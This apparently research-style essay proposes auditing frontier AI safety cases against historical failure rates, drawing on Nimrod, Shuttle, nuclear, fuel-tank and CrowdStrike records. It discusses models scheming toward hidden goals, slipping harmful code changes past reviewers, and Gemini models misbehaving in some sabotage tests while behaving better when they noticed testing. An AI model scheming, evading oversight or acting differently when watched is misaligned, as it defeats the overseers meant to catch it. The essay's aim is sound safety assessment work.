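# Applying outside-view audits to frontier AI safety cases

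## What safety cases and outside-view audits are

A safety case explains why a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical works write safety cases to get a licence, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have started to write them too. A typical case is based on the details of the system, such as which requests a filter blocks and which logs a team watches. An outside-view audit checks that reasoning against history. The auditor asks how often comparable safeguards (human or software measures meant to prevent or limit harm) have failed, and whether the case depends on its own safeguards doing much better.

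### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective is the standard the system has to meet, ideally stated as a number. In the paper's illustration, risk becomes unacceptable at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is a tree of smaller claims that, if all true, imply that the system meets the objective. The evidence consists of observable facts that bear on the claims at the bottom of the tree, such as test results or records of how the company handles incidents. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, including the model version, who may use it and for how long. Reviewers start from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. A developer can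 follow every accepted practice and still have no safety case, because it has to show that the system meets the objective.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, drew up a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through part of it. Simplified, and with some of the evidence filled in, it runs:

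- Claim: deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Sub-claim A: the model would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, even with no safeguards.
    - Evidence: on a suite of vulnerability tasks, the model scored no higher than the baseline for an apprentice in cybersecurity.
  - Sub-claim B: if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days.
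    - Sub-claim B1: monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
      - Evidence: output from automated analysis of dark-web chat groups, and intelligence that companies' security teams share.
    - Sub-claim B2: the developer takes the model offline within one day of learning that the top claim no longer holds.
      - Evidence: a successful test of the emergency protocol.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. One defeater for B2 is that a drill shows only that engineers can take the model offline in a day, not that executives would let them while the model is earning money. One for B1 is that victims of serious attacks sometimes don't disclose them, so monitoring misses those attacks.

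The developer can resolve a defeater by providing better evidence, changing the system so that the doubt no longer applies, or accepting what remains as a residual risk and explaining why it is tolerable. Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and testing safety cases. Under its rules, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top-level claim.

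### Where the method comes from

Safety cases first appeared formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety had traditionally meant following set design rules. Buhl and colleagues report that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case makes the company responsible for that examination. The defence, aerospace and self-driving car industries adopted safety cases later.

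Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks for managing risk from their models, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" for training runs. Google DeepMind has also published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety assurance, object that AI safety cases mostly argue, at release, that testing has found no problems, whereas safety cases in engineering follow a system from design to decommissioning. This matters for an audit because a safeguard that worked at release may have deteriorated a year later.

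### Unable, prevented or trusted

How a developer argues that a model is safe depends on what the model can do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts these arguments into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A red team, a group that deliberately attacks the system, lists ways the model or its users might cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan, and the developer fine-tunes the model to do as well on them as it can. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it could not cause the harm. This inference can be wrong because the tasks may be poor proxies, the fine-tuning may not have drawn out everything the model can do, or attackers may think of something the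 red team missed. Sub-claim A above is an inability claim, as is Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rests on the model lacking the stealth and awareness of its own situation that it would need to do severe harm while pursuing hidden goals.

In a control argument, the developer grants that the model might be capable of harm and relies on safeguards to prevent it. The reasoning has the same structure as before, except that the red team now has to get past the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) is a published example. It estimates how much the AI system would add to what attackers can already do, using a model it describes as a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

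A trustworthiness argument claims that the model could do the harm but won't, because it behaves as intended across a wide range of situations. Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to use, because users collectively put more effort into breaking a model than testers do, and some inputs that set off bad behaviour are too rare to come up in testing. A deference argument relies on AI advisers' judgement of other AI systems, after someone has established that the advisers are trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in roughly this order as models become more capable.

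Outside-view audits are most useful for control arguments, because filters, monitoring teams and shutdown procedures have predecessors with track records. They can also help assess inability arguments, which depend on tests, because someone may have measured how often such tests miss things. Buhl and colleagues point out that once a model crosses the thresholds for dangerous capability, the developer can no longer use an inability argument and has to argue some other way.

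### The inside view and the outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes two ways to forecast how long a project will take. A planner can think through the parts of the project and what might delay each of them, or ask how long similar projects usually take. Later writers call these the inside view and the outside view. People rely heavily on the inside view, even when they know how long earlier projects took, and they underestimate how long their own will take. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy.

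In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students how long they would take to finish their theses. The students' average estimate was 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55.5 days on average, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted. Even the students' worst-case estimates were about a week too short on average, which is a reason to worry about safety cases that rely on "conservative" assumptions chosen by the people who wrote them.

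Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people are bad at judging this intuitively. A safety case whose sub-claims must all hold has the same structure. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment with just seven components and found that, if the components were independent, 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

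Kahneman and Tversky add that knowing a case well, or being deeply involved in it, makes it look unique and makes the record of other cases look irrelevant. To correct for this, they propose that the forecaster pick a reference class (a set of past cases to compare the present one with), work out how outcomes were distributed in that class, and make an intuitive estimate of the present case. The forecaster then judges how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before, and moves the estimate towards the class average, further if they have predicted poorly. For example, an editor may like a manuscript better than 95% of others, but editors' impressions are a weak guide to sales, so the best forecast lies between the top 5% of sales and the average for books of that type.

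They acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure, though planners of large projects later built reference class forecasting on the same idea. Predicting when a thesis will be finished is also very different from claiming that a system is safe, so we need separate evidence to determine whether safety cases suffer from the same optimism.

### The audit in five steps

An outside-view audit applies this kind of correction to claims in a safety case, such as sub-claim B1, that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day.

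1. Restate the claim as a failure rate. B1 allows no misses and no late detections, in any number of attacks.
2. Compare the safeguard with a reference class. For B1 that might be earlier attacks of a new kind, and how long defenders took to notice them.
3. Collect the failure records for that class and work out the base rate, which is the frequency of the outcome in it.
4. Combine the base rate with the case's own evidence. Good test results should move the estimate away from the base rate, by more if results of that sort have predicted performance in real use.
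5. Limit what the case may claim. A claim limit is the best reliability that a case may claim for a kind of safeguard, whatever its own analysis. A developer who needs more than the limit allows has to add safeguards, narrow the use or settle for a weaker claim.

A developer can lose a safeguard in three ways, which makes failure records easy to misread. A safeguard fails on demand when it does not work on an occasion when it should (a demand), as when a monitoring tool receives clear traces of an attack and raises no alarm. People bypass a safeguard when they get harm past it even though it is working exactly as built. Attackers would bypass the monitoring tool, for example, by moving their planning to a channel it does not read. A safeguard lapses when people switch it off, leave it untested, let it go out of date or never apply it where the safety case assumes they have. The monitoring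 tool would lapse if the developer's subscription to the intelligence feed ran out and nobody noticed.

Each of these needs to be counted separately. The probability of failure on demand is the fraction of demands on which the safeguard fails, and repeated testing can estimate it. The rate of bypass depends on how hard people are trying and what they have learned from each other, so last year's figure may be too low. Tests tend to miss lapse, because whoever runs the test first makes sure that the safeguard is on. A safety case can therefore contain excellent figures for failure on demand and no information about lapse.

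An outside-view audit differs from red-teaming, checking the argument's logic, and compliance auditing. Red-teamers look for specific holes in a specific system so that the developer can fix them, but finding none doesn't establish how many remain. The outside view needs no theory of how the safeguard will fail. A logic check establishes whether the sub-claims, if true, would imply the claim, so an argument can pass even if it overstates the reliability of every sub-claim. Compliance auditors check whether the developer did what its own policy or the law requires, so a developer could pass by running its filter exactly as promised, even if filters of that type let through, say, one bad request in ten.

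### What already exists

The outside-view audit combines existing practices. Its core is Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, and parts of the rest are already in the literature on AI safety cases. In a checklist of defeaters for developers, Barrett and colleagues include the planning fallacy and ask whether developers have set aside time and resources "based on a realistic reference class". They also suggest comparing evaluation methods with independent baselines. These entries come close to an outside-view audit, but the reference class is for the work of finishing the safety case, and neither entry requires a safeguard's failure record. Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write a "risk case", the argument that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case.

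The numbers in a safety case often have to come from judgement. Barrett and colleagues had 50 instances of the language model GPT-4o-mini play a panel of experts. The simulated panel estimated a 67% chance that developers' incentives would count against a shutdown, which is the defeater to B2. An outside-view auditor would look for data on how often companies have withdrawn a profitable product when their own rules required it.

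As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete outside-view audit of an AI safety case. The closest is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which reviews Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument's logic, defeaters and evidence, and found important gaps. They took something like the outside view on one point. Google DeepMind assumes that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers responded with two incidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment sent millions of orders to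 the market in 45 minutes.

Two such cases are enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen. They do not show how often it happens, because that would also require counting the released updates that did no harm. The reviewers graded the test results in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they thought probabilities would be too subjective. They name the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as the closest work to their own.

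*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) does use base rates, but to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe as a whole. One group of comparisons, which includes the extinction of island birds after mammals invaded, gives figures from 0 to 67%. The weighted average is 6.69% using the arithmetic mean and 0.524% using the geometric mean. A range this wide seems unlikely to settle any decision.

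*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Aircraft designers can aim their safety arguments at fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. AI alignment research has no comparable number, because it lacks base rates, the systems keep changing, and nobody can list all the ways they might fail. That seems right for catastrophes, but it is much less clearly right for content filters or monitoring teams, which fail often enough, in AI and outside it, for someone to have counted the failures.

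## Evidence that safety cases understate risk

The argument for an outside-view audit is strongest if safety cases tend to understate risk. Students' optimism about their theses doesn't establish that they do. Most of the direct evidence comes from inquiries after accidents, which are a poor guide to the typical safety case. A British review of risk studies for fuel tanks is better evidence, because the reviewers didn't select the studies for their link to an accident.

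### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped into a bay low in the fuselage and touched a pipe at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire suppression system.

Nimrod XV230 had a safety case, finished the year before the aircraft was lost. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on it, a Ministry of Defence team completed it, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the risk of fire at the hot pipe. BAE did not disclose at the handover meetings how much was unfinished. QinetiQ signed off the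 work without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He already knew which hazard had mattered, but leaving the analysis of a potentially catastrophic fire unfinished was a fault even without hindsight.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That is a crude outside view, and an auditor could make the same mistake. Thirty years of flying is weak evidence that an ageing aircraft won't have a rare fire, and the records of smaller failures were less reassuring. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress. According to Chapter 13 of the review, managers did not monitor trends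 in leaks or analyse past duct failures.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. The people who write these safety cases argue that the equipment is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and they tend to give the answer the customer wants. Auditors look at the process more than the substance. The people who operate the equipment have too little say. For example, few staff at the Nimrods' base even knew the safety case existed. An earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had heard several of the same complaints about railway safety cases.

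### The Shuttle and nuclear reactors

Unlike a rating such as "tolerable", a probability of failure can be scored against later events if there are enough of them. According to the philosopher Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), NASA managers told the commission on the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

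NASA lost two of its 135 Shuttle missions (about 1 in 68), Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been about 39%.

Engineers at Thiokol, the company responsible for the booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger because cold could stop the rockets' seals from working. Price relates that NASA officials objected and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The managers had the same evidence as the engineers but were under pressure to launch. The engineers were also taking the inside view, so detailed knowledge does not by itself make people optimistic.

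Feynman's appendix to the commission's report also contains an outside view. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The Shuttle's record falls between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100.

In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so about 0.7 core melts would be expected at that rate. Five large power reactors had melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If these meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more at the study's rate would be about 1 in 1,000.

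The accidents were not independent, since one earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the American study did not cover. Leaving out Chernobyl and counting Fukushima once leaves two accidents, which a rate of 1 in 20,000 would produce about one time in seven. Critics can reply that analysts tend to underrate events like a flood that disables several reactors together, so counting Fukushima once hides part of the error.

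The operating record alone is unlikely to settle this dispute, because it fits both estimates that were about right and estimates that were several times too low. Macleod and Thompson (2015), inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, write in *Limitations and Uncertainties in the Analysis of Major External and Internal Hazards* that limited experience of rare events leaves significant uncertainty in hazard analysis.

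### Fuel tanks after Buncefield

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in southern England overflowed and the vapour exploded. Companies with similar depots then had to work out how reliable their protection against overfilling needed to be, and sent their studies to the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) drew on 15 of these studies and examined seven in detail, chosen to cover different sites and ways of transferring fuel.

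In a layer of protection analysis, the analyst estimates how often something will start an overfill, such as an operator sending fuel to the wrong tank. The analyst then multiplies that by the chance that each safeguard fails, and by the chance that the spill leads to a death:

Fatal accidents per year = starting events per year × chance that every safeguard fails × chance of ignition, of someone being nearby and of that person dying

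If the estimated risk is above the company's target, the company needs another safeguard, and the size of the gap shows how reliable that safeguard must be. Because the analyst multiplies many numbers to get the estimate, a little optimism in each can make it far too low.

The most common fault, found in all 15 studies, was taking figures from the tables in an international standard without justifying them for the site. Company B (the review gives no names) also used failure data for a different model of controller from the one on site, and took some of its figures for human error from a worked example whose numbers were fictitious. Its calculations included two fuel detectors per tank that it had not yet installed. It put the chance of missing a spill at 1.9% with the detectors, but the reviewers would accept no figure below 75% without them.

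Many studies also treated safeguards as independent when they shared parts. Company D estimated how often a ship would arrive with too much fuel and overfill a given tank. It multiplied four deliveries a year by the chance that the ship carried more than its documents showed (0.01), that an outside checker missed this (0.001), that the operator monitoring the transfer missed it (0.75), that a second operator at the tank missed it (0.001), and that this tank was the one affected (1 in 9):

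4 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.75 × 0.001 × 1/9 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹ per year

That is once in 300 million years, before counting any alarms. Yet both operators and the first alarm seem to have relied on the same automatic gauge, so a fault in that gauge could have made all three fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. In other studies, two alarms shared a sensor or a controller, or the operator filling the tank was also the one meant to answer the alarm.

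Some analysts counted low staffing twice, first as a reason nobody would be near a fire and again as a reason a fire would be unlikely to kill anyone. Company G cut its estimate tenfold because of staff training, a fire alarm and emergency procedures, none of which Chambers and colleagues thought it should have counted.

Only one study included a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the answer changes when the inputs do, and it varied only one input. The others gave the regulator no way to see whether a conclusion depended on a guess. When the reviewers put more realistic values into Company B's calculation, the estimated frequency rose from 3.79 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.0 × 10⁻³ a year, about 21 times higher. At the higher frequency, Company B needed an extra safeguard that failed no more than once in about 8,000 demands, rather than once in about 380.

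Not all the errors made the tanks look safer. The reviewers thought that Company B had perhaps been too pessimistic about its operators, and that Company G had been too pessimistic about its gauging system. Eleven of the 15 studies recommended new or better protection against overfilling, and only three claimed that the existing systems met the target. Most companies therefore reached a sensible decision despite the errors.

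The reviewers knew the sites only from documents and judged the numbers against standards and expert opinion. They did not count how often tanks had overflowed. The review is good evidence that such studies contain errors that lower their risk estimates, but it can't show how far those estimates were from the real risk.

The industry received better guidance in 2009, but the problem remained when regulators reviewed another set of studies. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) again reports faults in how the studies treated data, independence and human error. Some companies assumed that operators would make a mistake only once in 1,000 tasks and called this a mid-range value, while the regulator's specialists considered it very low. One engineer did not know where the company's error rates came from, only that the company had always used them.

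### Criticism of AI safety cases

AI safety cases have no comparable record of accidents, so critics have focused on how developers write them. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to guide a model's development, as in aerospace, where engineers' decisions during development make a system safe to use. They credit the existing work with rigorous evaluation methods, but fear that AI safety cases will become "paper safety", documents that approve decisions already made.

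A safety case written late in development could understate risk because the developer has fewer ways to respond to bad news. Early on, the developer can change the training data or method. Once the model is finished, the developer has to delay the release, add safeguards or explain the problem away. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whom Haddon-Cave cites, calls a safety case that explains problems away an "apologetic safety case". It avoids uncomfortable facts so that nobody has to consider a redesign.

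Feakins and colleagues want developers to keep a hazard log and record what they did about each hazard during development, at release and afterwards. Their criticism of the method seems right, but they mostly review sketches and templates, and they don't show that any particular estimate of AI risk is too low.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that writing a safety case requires researchers to argue that the model is safe while under pressure to make the company look good. He thinks the company very likely wouldn't stop if they failed to make a good case. He therefore expects safety cases to be bad and employees to look less hard for evidence of danger.

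Greenblatt wants companies to publish risk reports instead. These would set out the strongest arguments for and against there being a serious risk, along with incidents, broken commitments, staff interviews and gaps in the evidence. Outside reviewers would comment on the report and on anything the company had removed from it.

Greenblatt considers the objection that this is too lenient on companies. A company can avoid looking for evidence of danger, so perhaps it should have to prove safety, and the public should hear "they can't argue for safety" rather than "there's no compelling evidence for risks". He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a poor safety case would provoke strong action. He would still have developers try to write a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

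This is a prediction about how people will behave, and Greenblatt offers no data on AI safety cases that have understated risk, but it fits what happened with the Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues reply, in effect, that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence of risk throughout development.

Changing the type of document may not help much. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, but *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the first one, says it leaves out some catastrophic risks. The commentary proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section that explains each omission.

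Some testimony also favours writing safety cases. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says that the team had already written detailed cases for hypothetical future models. He says that working on a real one made them establish what security and what evidence from inside the model they actually had, and that this usefully changed their priorities. This is a developer's account of its own work, but it describes the opposite of the effect Greenblatt expects.

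### How far the evidence goes

Long inquiries into aircraft safety cases usually follow accidents, so the cases they examine may be worse than most. By 2014 three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in one standard notation, according to Feakins and colleagues, and we can't infer from an inquiry into one crash how many of the others were as bad. The Shuttle example has a similar bias, since the losses are why people remember the managers' figure. The fuel-tank review largely avoids this bias, so it should carry more weight, even though it is less dramatic. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case also found important gaps and did not follow an accident, but it covers only one case.

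Some regulated safety cases are deliberately cautious. Nuclear engineers, for example, often assume that some safety equipment has already failed and check whether the plant could cope. Under the standard behind the fuel-tank studies, a company may not claim that an ordinary control system fails on fewer than one demand in ten, whatever its own analysis shows, though several companies claimed lower failure rates anyway. Cautious assumptions can offset optimistic ones elsewhere in the same case, but they don't account for a hazard that the case omits.

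A safety case that understates risk can still make a system safer if writing it leads engineers to fix something. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases improve safety, though most practitioners believe they do. Such evidence is hard to produce for rare accidents. Even Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

This evidence justifies checking AI safety cases for optimism, but not applying a standard correction, such as multiplying every AI risk estimate by 21.

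### What failure records can correct

A risk estimate can be too low because the assessors were overconfident, wanted a low number, made a mistake or missed a hazard. Failure records help much more with some of these causes than with others.

Outside-view audits help most when analysts are overconfident in good faith. Company D's analysts may have found each of their numbers plausible, but a count of overfills at similar depots would probably show that a frequency of once in 300 million years is absurd, even if nobody could say which number was wrong. Chambers and colleagues did something similar informally with Company A, where a "reality check" suggested that the claimed frequency was too low.

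Plain errors are usually easier to find by reading the safety case than by comparing its risk estimate with a base rate. A base rate may show that the estimate is wrong, but it won't show that three safeguards depend on one gauge. If the auditor only replaces the company's estimate with a better one, the safeguards will still depend on that gauge.

Records do less to correct bias from incentives, because someone who wants a low risk estimate can choose a flattering reference class or leave out awkward incidents. BAE knew about the Nimrod's open hazards but kept that information from its customer, so an auditor would have needed access to BAE's files more than a better base rate.

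Hazards missing from a safety case are the hardest for an outside-view audit to address. A failure rate for fire suppression systems would not have exposed the danger in the Nimrod's bay, because the bay had no such system. Failure records for whole systems, such as the count of 121 failed rockets, are better for this because they include causes that nobody predicted. Frontier AI has few such records for severe harm, so an auditor will often have to work from the failure rates of individual safeguards. Correcting those rates will not account for a danger that the safety case never mentions.

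## Restating a safety case as failure rates

An auditor can compare a claim with failure records only if the claim specifies what counts as a failure and how many failures the case can tolerate. Google DeepMind's May 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro specifies neither. It concludes that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers had to work out what that sentence covered before they could test it, and an outside-view audit has to begin the same way.

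### Finding the claims that matter most

The case is about scheming, in which a misaligned model pursues its own goals covertly. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, which is the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did badly on tests of both.

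The auditor can see how much the conclusion depends on a claim by supposing the claim is false and checking whether the conclusion still holds. If the stealth tests were wrong, it would still hold as long as the model lacked situational awareness. But if a model could cause severe harm with neither ability, the argument would fail whatever the tests showed. The claim that severe harm requires both abilities is therefore the one to examine first.

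The auditor then asks the same question about whatever supports that claim. Google DeepMind bases the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees, and argues that ordinary oversight keeps employees from doing severe harm. The comparison assumes that oversight of employees has worked that well, that the company will watch AI systems at least as closely, and that AI systems resemble employees in the ways that matter.

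Oversight is a safeguard, so this inability argument contains a control argument. This helps an auditor, because human oversight has a long record of successes and failures. The reviewers noticed the ambiguity on their first reading but listed it among the points they would have developed with more time.

Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months. They read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before discussing it, so that nobody's first impression would steer the group. Later, two of them each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters in every element and criticised the other's list. The same method is suited to extracting claims. If two auditors working separately produce very different lists, both have probably missed something.

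### What a checkable claim contains

For each important claim, the auditor writes down the safeguard, what counts as failure, the unit of the failure rate, the expected number of demands, who or what opposes the safeguard, and how long the claim must hold. The table lists these items for the claim about oversight. The right-hand column is one possible restatement, for a model that writes code.

| Detail | In Google DeepMind's case | In a form that records can check |
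|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | "Default oversight", with no account of who reviews what or who can intervene | An engineer approves every code change the model submits |
| Failure | "Severe harm", undefined | The engineer approves a change that weakens a safety system |
| Unit | None | Per harmful change submitted |
| Demands | Unknown | A range for the number of harmful changes a misaligned model would submit |
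| Opposition | A misaligned model, possibly faster than any employee | The same model, able to learn from rejected changes |
| Duration | About four months, with no measurable condition for ending sooner | Four months, or until the model, its tools or the review process changes |

Filling in the right-hand column usually requires information from the developer, and the reviewers had little of it. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim and commented on a draft, but the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research.

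The reviewers defined severe harm themselves, as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers answered that the company still has to specify which harms its own case covers. That seems right, since an auditor who doesn't know the threshold can't tell which past incidents to count.

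The safety case was also unclear about what the system included. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and the number of demands might differ by orders of magnitude between the two. The reviewers drew up their own description of the system with 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve actions. Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model.

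Developers should explain why a safety case holds for the stated duration. Google DeepMind extends its case to the model's immediate successors within four months. During that time, the company's engineers are trying to make models better at planning and at understanding their context, and the case depends on the model being bad at some of these things.

Finally, the auditor needs a target to compare the rate with. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, set no explicit acceptance criteria for misalignment. The April 2026 version adds a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, above which the company will periodically assess the remaining risk. It requires that risk to be at "an acceptable level" but gives no figure. Where a developer sets no number, the auditor can still calculate the failure rate that the safety case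 implies and ask whether the developer would defend it in public.

### Small rates at scale

A filter that misses one harmful request in 1,000 sounds reliable. If people send it 50,000 harmful requests a month, it lets about 50 through. That may be tolerable for insults. For help with a weapon, where one success could be enough, the auditor needs the chance of at least one miss. If each demand fails independently with probability *p*, then over *n* demands:

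Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 demands, this gives:

- 100 demands: 1%
- 10,000 demands: 63%
- 50,000 demands: 99.3%

Real demands are often not independent. A filter that blocks a request today will probably block the identical request tomorrow, so repeating it adds little risk. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it and pass it on, so one miss may become thousands. For safeguards that face attackers, a rate per unit of effort, such as the share of skilled teams that get past the filter within 40 hours, is usually more informative than a rate per request.

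The unit is just as important for claims about a model's inclinations. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with a red-teaming auditor. Someone auditing the safety case can't multiply 2.5% by the number of times people use the model, because the researchers designed the scenarios to look for sabotage. The audit also needs an estimate of how often real work resembles those scenarios. Suppose one session in 10,000 does, and a company runs a million sessions a day. The model would then face about 100 such situations daily and misbehave in two or three of them. The one in 10,000 is invented, and the result changes in proportion to it, so a developer who relies on a low rate of misbehaviour should measure the real frequency.

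The rate in real use could be higher than 2–3%, because Gemini sometimes recognised that it was being tested and usually behaved more safely when it did.

### Are CrowdStrike and Knight Capital a reference class?

The reviewers offered the CrowdStrike outage and the Knight Capital trading loss as counter-examples to Google DeepMind's claim about people under ordinary oversight. Only the CrowdStrike outage meets their own definition, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital lost about $460 million and nobody died, so that loss falls below their threshold.

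The incidents alone show only that such failures are possible. For CrowdStrike, however, an auditor can estimate a failure rate, because a rough count of harmless updates is available. The company sells security software and regularly sends out new settings that tell it which threats to look for. On 19 July 2024, it sent settings that the software could not interpret, and Windows machines crashed. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), a senior vice president of the company told Congress that it had updated customers for a decade "without such an incident". He also said that it released 10 to 12 updates a day, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024).

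If that pace held for the whole decade, which Meyers did not say, the company sent out around 40,000 updates and one of them caused a global outage:

- 11 updates a day × 365 days × 10 years ≈ 40,000 updates
- 1 outage ÷ 40,000 updates = 1 in 40,000 per update
- 1 in 40,000 × about 4,000 updates a year ≈ 1 in 10 per year

The same record can be reported as a failure rate of one in 40,000 per event, which sounds excellent, or one in ten per period, which sounds alarming. Either figure could appear in a safety case, so an auditor should always convert a rate per event into a rate for the period the case covers.

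Neither figure is the failure rate of CrowdStrike's checks, because a check is only tested when an update is faulty, and most updates were presumably sound. Meyers said that this kind of fault, a mismatch between the settings and the software's rules, had never occurred before. If so, the checks faced one demand of this kind and failed it. They may have caught many other faults, but the testimony doesn't include a count. An auditor who used one in 40,000 as the probability of failure on demand would make the checks look far more reliable than the evidence supports.

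The estimate also rests on a single event at a company chosen because of that event. A fair reference class would include security companies that sent out updates for ten years and never caused an outage, which would probably lower the rate. For Knight Capital, the reviewers give no count of software releases that went well.

Both incidents were accidents, so they also differ from scheming, which is deliberate. A saboteur can look for gaps that an accident would slip through only by luck, so each attempt should be more likely to succeed. Google DeepMind could reply that an accident slipping past reviewers doesn't show that a saboteur could, but this makes the reply weak. The reviewers' appendix briefly mentions a closer match, Société Générale, the French bank that lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised positions. Because the trader concealed his positions deliberately,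 the case is better evidence that insider harm is possible than that such harm needs little stealth.

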